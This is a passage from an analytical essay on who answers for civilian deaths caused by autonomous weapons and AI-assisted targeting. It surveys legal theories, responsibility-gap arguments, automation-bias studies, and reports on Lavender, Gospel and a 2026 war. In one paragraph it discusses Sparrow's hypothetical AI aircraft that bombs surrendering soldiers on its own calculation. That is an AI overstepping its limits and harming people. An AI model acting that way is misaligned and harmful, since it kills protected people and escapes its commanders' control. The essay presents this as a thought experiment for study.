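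The danger is that when many people contribute to a strike, each can blame the others. Some legal questions also require a classification, such as whether Article 36 covers the captain's planning agent. Distributed agency is not new to war. An artillery battery divides its work among observers, people who calculate the aim, and gunners, yet armies still hold its officers responsible. The difference, according to Bode, is that people now share some of the thinking with machines, not just physical tasks. This describes the planning agent well, but is less true of a drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has chosen.

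War torts would reduce blame-shifting. Crootof suggests treating the state as a stand-in for everyone who designs, makes, programs and uses the weapon. The families could then receive compensation without proving whose contribution was decisive, which the state could investigate separately.

### The case for keeping the analogies

Lawyers have long extended old categories to new things. In 1868 European powers renounced certain explosive projectiles because they caused needlessly cruel wounds, and lawyers now apply the same principle to every weapon. More recently, people disagreed about whether any law governed cyber operations. Comparisons with physical space contributed to a growing consensus that international law does, according to Just Security.

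Lawyers can also use different analogies for different questions. Crootof gives the example of self-driving trucks that travel between Texas and California. It may make sense to treat such a truck as a vehicle for speed limits and as a driver or employee for crash liability. Similarly, an army could review the captain's drones as weapons and borrow from command responsibility to tell officers how to supervise them. The lawyer must explain which feature of the machine matters for each question, and must not change analogies mid-argument.

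Two analogies can give opposite answers to the same question, as the weapon and combatant analogies do for a system that cannot recognise civilians. But lawyers can give reasons for preferring one answer. If the duty to distinguish binds people rather than objects, as Sassòli argues, the weapon analogy is the right one for that question.

Armies also need rules before diplomats can agree on new ones. The Geneva talks still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and armies are fielding new systems every year. Rules written for one technology can fail quickly. Crootof notes that an early ban on bombing from the air did not outlast the invention of the aeroplane. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer whom she cites, would rather insist on strict compliance with the existing law of war than create a special regime for each new technology.

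Even war torts began as an analogy to accidents caused by industrial machines. American courts also commonly apply strict liability to people who keep dangerous animals. Crootof abandons the animal comparison because the law of war contains so little about animals, but the comparison is useful if lawyers look to domestic law instead.

She could accept most of this, because she objects to transferring a whole body of law to autonomous weapons, not to borrowing from it. The remaining disagreement is about how much new law states need, which depends on the system. If the army freezes the software in the captain's drones and tests it properly, the main gap in the law is compensation for the families. Malware that spreads by itself, or a planning agent whose behaviour changes with the reports it reads, would also need new standards for testing and review.

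## Who answers for harm that nobody intended

The framings lead to different answers in the invented case because nobody wanted to kill the three people. If someone had, every framing would hold that person responsible for using a machine to commit a crime, whether lawyers called the machine a weapon or a soldier. Instead, the software misidentified a civilian vehicle as a supply truck, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone can justly be held responsible for a mistake like that.

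### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument began outside warfare, with Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which discussed learning machines in general. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, and Matthias thought this fair only if they can predict its behaviour. But a machine that learns from its surroundings changes as it works and has to make mistakes to learn, so its manufacturer and operator cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do. Matthias concluded that it is unjust to hold them responsible. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

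The weak point in his argument is that it requires people to predict the specific mistake. Nobody can tell in advance which vehicle the captain's drone will misidentify, but testers can estimate how often it will misidentify one. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden cannot predict whom it will bite, but his neighbours will still blame him for keeping it. His argument is stronger for machines that keep learning in the field, because tests done in January are poor evidence of how the machine will behave in June.

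Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all:

- It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who is justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
- The candidates for an autonomous weapon's killings are the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself.
- None of these candidates is justly responsible.
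- It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appeal to respect. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, we treat that enemy like vermin, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds the practical point that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them.

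To argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The software has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The designers built the aircraft to make its own choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for this one. The officer who sent it into battle did not decide whom it would attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. In Sparrow's view, the more autonomous a machine is, the weaker the case for holding its designers or commanders responsible.

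The captain's drone is not much like this aircraft. It made the kind of targeting error that Sparrow excludes from his example, and he writes that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. It is also hard to see how his aircraft could act for reasons of its own without anyone being to blame for what it does. If it really acts for such reasons, it begins to look like something people could blame, and if it doesn't, the designers and the officer look responsible again. Sparrow accepts that such machines would fall into a grey area between determined systems and full moral agents, and his argument depends on that area being wide.

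Human Rights Watch made the legal version of the argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes its conclusion that there would be gaps in both direct and command responsibility. A court could convict someone who deliberately sent an autonomous weapon against civilians, though those involved might try to blame one another. If the weapon attacked civilians unexpectedly, its user would lack the required intent, and the user's commander would have no guilty subordinate to punish.

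The report also suggested that, for some legal purposes, such a weapon would be closer to a soldier than to an inanimate object. Comparing the weapon to a soldier creates part of the gap. When a shell lands in the wrong place, nobody expects the shell to have committed a crime, so nobody is troubled that it hasn't.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

To convict someone, a criminal court normally has to find both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. State of mind matters especially in war because so much killing is lawful. Destroying a truck with a missile may be a legitimate attack or a war crime, depending on who was inside and what the attacker knew. If every mistaken killing were a crime, soldiers would go to prison for errors that no amount of care could have prevented.

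Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, separates the act in the crime of attacking civilians from its circumstances. The act is directing an attack, and the crucial circumstance is that the people attacked are civilians. The attacker must intend the act, but courts differ on what mental state the circumstance requires. In its Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found it enough that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians. Gaeta reads this as accepting recklessness. The International Criminal Court's rules are stricter and require intent for the circumstance too.

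A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. Suppose the captain had read in a test report that the software mistook bakery vans for army trucks, but still launched the drones over a busy road. Judges who followed the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict him. The International Criminal Court probably could not, unless its judges read "intent" to include knowingly accepting a risk, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*.

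This dispute also arises without AI. Gaeta points out that, on the narrow reading, the court cannot try most indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon the attacker used. The main exception is an attack that causes excessive harm to civilians, which the Rome Statute expressly covers, but only in international armed conflicts. Heller notes that the Rome Statute generally requires intent or knowledge, while customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness. A reckless captain's guilt may therefore depend on which court tries him.

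A general's knowledge is also harder to assess when his army uses a weapon many times. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 1% of engagements, any single engagement will probably go well. Over 300 independent engagements, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%, so a general who orders all 300 can be almost certain that something will go wrong. Yet he doesn't know that any particular attack will hit civilians, and generals who order long artillery barrages are in the same position. Criminal law mostly judges one attack at a time, so it is badly suited to a policy that will cause a predictable number of mistakes when nobody can predict which attacks will go wrong.

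Gaeta suggests that someone who keeps attacking with a weapon after it has struck the wrong targets might have the necessary intent. Heller agrees that such a person could hardly plead ignorance. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest for the first people killed by a fault, provided that someone investigates their deaths and tells the other units.

### Whose act was the strike?

A court has to establish that the captain did something before it considers what he knew. Nobody in the unit picked out the civilian vehicle, so a defence lawyer might argue that the drone attacked it, not the captain.

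Gaeta considers three theories of what counts as an act in criminal law. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar, thinks any physical performance is enough, so a robot acts whenever it moves its arm, even if a human steers it by remote control. The traditional theory requires a willed bodily movement, which excludes software. A theory now common in Germany and the Netherlands is based on whether conduct has an effect in the social sphere, and Gaeta thinks today's machines do not yet count as actors under that theory either. She rejects Hallevy's view and treats the machine as its user's tool.

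For crimes of unlawful attack, the prohibited act is to direct, make or launch an attack. Whoever uses the weapon does this, even if the software then selects the target, and even if it selects the wrong one. Someone who launches a missile also does this, even if a broken fin sends it off course. Gaeta also mentions a Tesla driver whom an American court convicted after his car, on Autopilot, killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019. Responsibility was easier to assign in that case, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road and could have braked.

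Her argument is sound, but it does not fill the gap. It shows that the captain attacked the vehicle but leaves open whether he had a guilty state of mind, which she acknowledges is the crucial issue.

Calling an autonomous drone a weapon rather than a subordinate weakens one objection to its use. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect their humanity. He concedes that the strongest form of this argument requires us to see the robot itself as the killer. If officers do the killing and the robot is their means, whether the attack is disrespectful depends essentially on convention. People who call the drone a subordinate therefore have a stronger moral objection to the same strike than people who call it a weapon.

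Developers are harder to prosecute for war crimes than users are. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, on weapons for no particular war. (The connection should be easier to prove against companies that retrain drone software for a war already under way.) She suggests that the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 could be treated as binding individuals as well as states, so that a serious breach could be a crime, but she thinks this idea still needs exploring.

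Heller is more optimistic about prosecuting programmers. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it cannot tell their uniforms from military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about this limitation, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is doubtful, because aiding normally requires a crime by someone else, and the officer has not committed one. A prosecutor might argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but would then have to prove the programmer's own intent or knowledge.

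### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

Heller's main reply to the gap argument is that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. A bomber crew commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries its bombs into a civilian area, and neither does a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he honestly believes they are Taliban fighters. Heller adds that an honest mistake rules out the required state of mind even if it was grossly negligent. If armies already accept such deaths, he argues, critics must show that autonomous weapons will cause more of them.

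Heller also answers the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of finding the guilty person when programmers, officers, reviewers and manufacturers all contributed. Software keeps records, so a criminal order should leave a trace. The more people are involved, the more likely it is that at least one of them knew of the danger. Even if the culprit is never identified, a court can still convict the commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Orić case that the subordinates need not be named, as long as they belonged to a group under their superior's control. Heller therefore expects autonomous weapons to add very little to the gap.

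Sparrow and Heller measure the gap differently. Suppose that human soldiers wrongly attack civilians 40 times in 1,000 engagements, and that someone is criminally to blame in 25 of those cases. Drones doing the same job wrongly attack civilians ten times, with nobody to blame in any of those cases. The drones are better on Heller's measure, because they leave ten attacks with nobody to blame, compared with 15 for the soldiers. They are worse on Sparrow's because, unlike with the soldiers, there is typically nobody responsible.

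On these invented figures, an army that followed Sparrow's position would accept 30 more wrongful attacks so that it could punish someone for most of them. Sparrow would answer that respect for people does not depend on adding up results. In his 2016 article, he objects that taking typical human conduct as the standard for robots relies on a controversial moral theory based essentially on consequences. His reply is coherent, but few civilians living near the front are likely to find it persuasive.

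Bo's 2025 reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the comparison between humans and machines. Armed forces mostly use AI in combination with people, so there is often no separate machine error to count. People label the training data and choose what the software looks for, and the software then influences what other people decide. There are also no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, so nobody can show that machines do better.

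The missing statistics weaken the case on both sides, since critics can't show that machines do worse either. Heller's logical point still holds, but his expectation that machines will eventually make fewer mistakes remains a forecast. Bo's point about mixed errors applies better to the captain's whole system than to one drone, because an investigator looking for a single culprit might find that everyone who contributed acted reasonably.

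Bo accepts that a gap already exists for human mistakes but denies that it has to exist. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, and the commander thinks the intelligence was good. On this view, calling the deaths a "mistake" can hide a faulty procedure that will lead to more deaths.

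She expects criminal law to place more weight on risks that people should have foreseen, and on failures to supervise. This is a prediction, because when she replied no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Such a change would need limits. Spadaro warns that convicting an operator who could neither stop the weapon nor understand how it worked comes close to punishing someone who is not at fault.

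(Bo also cites Gaeta for the view that it is unclear whether a strike caused by faulty software is the user's act. Gaeta raises that question, but her answer is that it is.)

### Guilt, state responsibility, payment and discipline

Much of this debate concerns criminal guilt, but people can also answer for a death through discipline and compensation. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a building held by the Taliban. US Central Command's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Without a criminal conviction, the military still disciplined 16 people and paid families $6,000 for each person killed.

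State responsibility depends on whether the act was the state's and whether it broke the law. Gaeta considers the first question's answer obvious. Soldiers are organs of the state, so an attack they launch is the state's act, whatever weapon they use.

The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin disagrees about weapons that no operator can stop. She thinks the link between any human decision and the resulting breach is then too weak, and would attribute the weapon's behaviour to the state by treating the weapon as under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that the rules on attribution require a person to have been acting for the state, as the captain was, but do not require anyone to have caused the breach. She also points out that Boutin relies on the decision to field a system when its operator can still intervene. There is no obvious reason why the same decision should count for less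 when the operator cannot. Gaeta's argument is stronger, and the alternative would let states blame software that nobody can explain.

It is harder to say whether the strike broke the law. Some lawyers think the rules on attacks implicitly permit honest and reasonable mistakes about a target. If they are right and the captain took proper care, the three deaths may have been lawful. Gaeta believes that many of the rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, make no exception for such mistakes. On her view, the state violated the law even if its captain was careful. This disagreement may matter more to the families than any argument about whether the drone resembles a soldier, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I provides compensation only for violations.

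A state can also pay without admitting a violation, as the United States did after Kunduz, but then the state decides how much to pay. Military discipline has a lower threshold than criminal law but usually still requires some carelessness.

Some philosophers would decide in advance who answers for unintended harm. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke instead distributes responsibility across the military chain of command.

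The blank-cheque proposal works for duties that people can take on voluntarily. A minister can promise to resign, see that the families receive money, and explain to them what happened, but she cannot volunteer to be guilty, because guilt depends on what she did and knew. The proposal still answers part of Sparrow's argument. The respect he demands requires someone to accept responsibility or be able to bear it, and a minister who keeps such a promise has arguably accepted it.

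The table applies each framing to the three deaths, assuming that neither the captain nor the developers knew of the fault. The state's duty under Article 91 is the same in every row because it depends on who launched the drones, not on how lawyers classify them.

| Framing | Who might answer | Rule | What someone must prove | Harm left without an answerable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | The captain, for launching it there; the state, for the attack | War crime of attacking civilians; Article 91 | Captain: intent or knowledge, or recklessness in some courts. State: a violation | An error that nobody foresaw, if the attack was otherwise lawful |
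| Equipment | The supplier, for a defect; the captain, for how he used it | Product liability, limited in the United States by the contractor defence | A defect, and that the government did not choose the design that caused it | Harm from a design the government approved, or where the law blocks the families' claim |
| Subordinate soldier | The captain, as the drone's superior; his own commander, as his | Command responsibility | A crime by a subordinate, effective control, and that the superior knew or should have known | All three deaths under present law, because a drone cannot commit the crime |
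| Staff officer or adviser | The captain, who approved the search area | Duty to verify targets; the Rendulic rule | That he had no reasonable grounds to trust the agent's proposal; for a crime, guilty intent or knowledge too | Harm from bad advice that he had good reason to trust |
| Agent with interests of its own | The developer or supplier, for breaking its promises to the army | Contract law | That the product did not meet the agreed terms | The families' loss, because the contract is with the army; also tendencies that no term covered |
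| No existing analogy | The state | A war tort, if states create one | A serious violation by the state's weapon, but nobody's fault | No unpaid loss once there is a violation, but possibly nobody to blame |

The developer and the supplier mainly face claims for money, and the captain is the only person most framings single out. In several rows he avoids blame by showing that he acted reasonably, so the better the army's tests and procedures, the more often nobody is personally to blame. This is a stronger reason to require payment even when nobody is at fault than to look for someone to convict, because a careful captain has done nothing to deserve conviction.

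### An objection to asking about compliance

All the rules in the table concern what happens after the strike. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, objects that a decade of work on responsible military AI has concentrated on making systems comply with the law. Lawful conduct is not always ethical, and she fears that labels such as "responsible AI" make the word "responsible" meaningless. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. She sees it as a relation between people, in which those who use force regard everyone affected as human beings rather than data points.

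She would ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what makes an instrument of violence legally compliant. In the invented case, this shifts attention from what the captain did that afternoon to the government that bought the drones. Even a lawful weapon could make its owner more willing to fight, or lead neighbouring countries to buy their own.

Her question is a useful one to add when governments and parliaments decide what to buy. It is hard to answer because it requires predicting how other states will act, and a country under invasion may reasonably think that giving up a weapon would bring more violence. It also leaves open who owes the three families an explanation. The legal questions still need to be asked, but an army could answer all of them correctly and still have been wrong to build the system.

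### How people assign blame

Courts assign blame, but so do commanders, voters and relatives. Psychologists have studied whether people judge machines and humans differently.

Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys for *AI in the Sky* (2019). Participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants, 72% were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable making these judgments applied the same standard to humans and machines, and more than 80% thought the missile strike was the right choice.

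Respondents nonetheless blamed humans and machines differently, depending on the choice each made. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's place in a military hierarchy, which offers justifications that people less readily extend to a machine. The surveys concern a deliberate choice, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would assign blame for a recognition error like the one that killed the three people.

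Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied a case closer to unintended harm in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). They gave 347 participants a story in which an AI system risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it knew of the risk. When the system was more sophisticated, they appeared to blame it more and the human user less. If this carries over to war, an army that exaggerates its drones' intelligence may make its officers look less responsible.

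The Dutch defence study that Spadaro cites is weaker evidence here, because it examined perceived agency rather than blame, and the two weapons it compared differed in more than their names.

Testing whether wording alone changes blame requires describing the same machine in different terms. In a 2022 paper, Markus Langer and colleagues varied the terms for civilian decision-making software, with samples of 397 and 622 people. Switching between terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" changed how complex the software seemed and how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. This makes an effect on blame plausible but does not demonstrate it. The gap between 72% and 51% in the missile surveys also suggests that descriptions matter, though "AI" and "autonomous drone" may have made people imagine different abilities. A direct test would give two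 groups the captain's case with identical facts, calling the drone a munition for one group and a robotic subordinate for the other.

Outside the laboratory, people often blame the nearest human. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots were still held responsible even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. The captain could therefore benefit from newspapers describing drones as intelligent and still be the person investigators blame.

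## Whether the human who approves an AI recommendation decides

In AI-assisted targeting, the person nearest to a strike may be an officer who approved one target on a list that software compiled. Investigators who blame the nearest person usually assume that this person chose the target. Armed forces treat the approval as proof that a human decided, while critics reply that the officer may have had no grounds for refusing. Bode warns that the human risks being "ornamental". Either side could be right about a given headquarters, depending on what the officer knows, how much time he has and how many mistakes he catches.

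### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two things people mean by "deciding". Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, a company's top executives may have the right to reject a division's project but routinely approve whatever the division sends them.

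In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one. His superior can also investigate, and she can always overrule him. If she learns what each project would bring, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she accepts his recommendation, because a project she chose blindly might be much worse. Rubber-stamping is therefore her best option as long as his aims are close enough to hers, and it isn't necessarily a sign of laziness or bias.

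Suppose she becomes informed in 20% of cases and he does in 90%, independently. She makes the choice in 20% of cases, and his recommendation prevails in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens. He therefore has real authority in most cases, even though she has formal authority in all of them.

She may have little reason to change this. If her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 80 on average, she can expect 77.6. Doubling her chance of being informed to 40% would raise this to 83.2, but she may have better uses for the time. A commander could make the same calculation about checking targets. But civilians suffer much of the harm from a bad recommendation, so a level of checking that suits him may be far too low for them.

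Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give the subordinate more real authority, such as when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. It also matters when the superior gets involved. Company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it reaches them usually have to approve it. An officer who first hears of a building when software nominates it for attack is in a similar position.

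A superior who has the right to decide can still accept a report without question, even when the stakes are enormous. In September 1983, as Arab News recounts, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the attack as confirmed because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov later said that nobody above him would have questioned a report of an attack. He was able to reject the system's warning because he had his own knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin.

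In the model, a superior who keeps overruling a human subordinate gives him less reason to investigate, so she may do better to intervene less. Software does not investigate less when it is overruled, so an army can check it as often as it likes. A commander can also gain real authority without checking each case, by restricting what the software may propose. If he rules out any building within 200 metres of a school, he has made a decision that matters, even if he then approves everything left on the list.

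### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, perhaps because it misclassified family homes as command posts. The reviewers reject 20% of the wrong targets and 2% of the right ones, which is 20 wrong targets and 18 right ones. They approve the other 962, of which 80 (about 8.3%) are wrong.

A human approved each of these 962 attacks, but the review only reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.3%, and reviewers missed four in five of the software's mistakes. The table varies the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch and keeps everything else the same.

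| Wrong targets caught | Nominations rejected | Nominations approved | Wrong targets approved | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 980 | 98 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 38 | 962 | 80 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 68 | 932 | 50 | 5.4% |
| 80% | 98 | 902 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 113 | 887 | 5 | 0.6% |

Reviewers in the top row reject right and wrong targets at the same rate, so they do no better than if they chose at random. Those in the bottom row largely determine which mistakes lead to attacks. There is no obvious point between the two rows where the humans begin to decide, so it makes more sense to ask how much real authority reviewers have than whether they have any.

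A second reviewer with the same 20% catch rate would remove another 16 wrong targets if he judged independently, but few or none if he read the same misleading summary as the first. If faster software raised the number of nominations to 5,000 and nothing else changed, the army would approve 400 wrong targets instead of 80, although the error rate would still be 8.3%.

### Experiments on machine advice

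The 20% in this example is invented. Researchers have tested how readily people accept bad advice from machines. Some of their tasks resemble military targeting much more closely than others.

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

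When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes.

These participants could not check the machine's answer because the symbol was gone. They had only an uncertain memory to set against a machine they thought competent, so they behaved much as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior would. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. An officer in a targeting cell, the team that prepares and checks targets, normally has evidence to consult. The experiments are a better guide to what the officer might do with no time to open the images or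 reports.

They also tested whether people defer more to a machine that seems more human. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, so anthropomorphism made only a small difference.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could check the evidence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which might be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident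 in AI.

Their measure counts every switch, including those where good advice corrected a mistake, so these percentages are not error rates. The task is closer to an image analyst's work than Holbrook's memory test is, but the participants were members of the public with only five practice rounds.

In 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3%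 for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

Military training may explain the difference, but so may timing, because the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying on such descriptions is a good habit in an army that reports its test results honestly, but it didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct.

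Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the study that comes closest to the conditions in a targeting cell. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) adds that participants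 approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer rather than the software. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because a reviewer can distrust software in general and still fail to see which of its nominations are wrong. The added detail may have helped participants judge the strike, or it may only have reassured them. Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die, so their caution may not last through months of real war.

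Advice can also change what officers think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command-post simulation. They then faced an invented dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had switched changed their answer again.

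The setting was realistic, but there was no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence and not mistakes. The nearly equal rates fit the comparison between AI and a staff officer, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed even a difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human advisers.

### Two older accidents

In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three people by Horowitz and Kahn's count. Paul Scharre of CNAS notes that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation had left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The crews had the formal authority to stop the launches but lacked the information to use it well.

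Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of the opposite error. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This contradicts Crootof's account, in which Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. In both accounts, the crew had data that should have stopped them from firing, so a person can have good information on a screen and still not be informed.

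### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about whether human reviewers have real authority concerns Israel's systems in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person whom the Lavender system had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that about one in ten of these people was wrongly marked, the same error rate as in the example above. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

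Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the senior officers who set that level held part of the real authority. The reviewer could still have had very little, since a commander who accepts weak evidence leaves him few grounds for rejecting a target. Nobody outside the military has published the review logs that could show how long reviewers spent or what they rejected.

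Gospel, which nominates buildings as targets, also raises the question of who decides how much to attack. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts used to find about 50 targets a year, but with AI systems they could reportedly produce up to 100 in a day. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, argue that such numbers threaten restraint in war even if every target is lawful. The law does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and they have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software partly removes that limit. A hundred officers could each approve a justified strike without anyone considering whether to destroy a hundred buildings.

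One possible remedy is a stricter proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. The rule could presume strikes unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this might encourage the enemy to hide among civilians. He also says the argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether armies in a conflict as bitter as this one would have destroyed much less without the software. Even so, the argument identifies a decision that no review of individual targets can cover.

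### The war with Iran

US Central Command says its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives about 86 seconds per target, which makes human approval sound like a formality.

The calculation is misleading because it assumes that one person reviewed the targets one at a time, starting when the war began. Fifty reviewers sharing the work would have had 72 minutes for each target. Armed forces also prepare target lists long before a war, so analysts may have studied some of these sites for months. The pace of the strikes is therefore very weak evidence of how long the reviews took.

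Review may be more hurried later in a war. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that forces get through their prepared list of targets in about two weeks and then start demanding new ones. An outsider looking for superficial review should therefore look more closely at the third week than at the first day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data and cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement is about formal authority, and no public evidence contradicts it. It does not address how much the people who made those decisions knew about each target beyond what the software showed them.

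During the war an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. As of September 2026 the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike, according to Arab News. Cooper's remarks about AI concerned the whole campaign and do not establish whether software nominated the site.

Even an admission that AI was involved would not establish the cause. The software might have misread an image, or it might have passed on an old record that would have misled a human analyst too. Investigators would need to know where the target came from, how recent the information was, and whether anyone checked it against another source. If a reviewer approved the strike from a single screen, Cooper's statement would still be true, but the reviewer would have had little real authority.

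### What to measure

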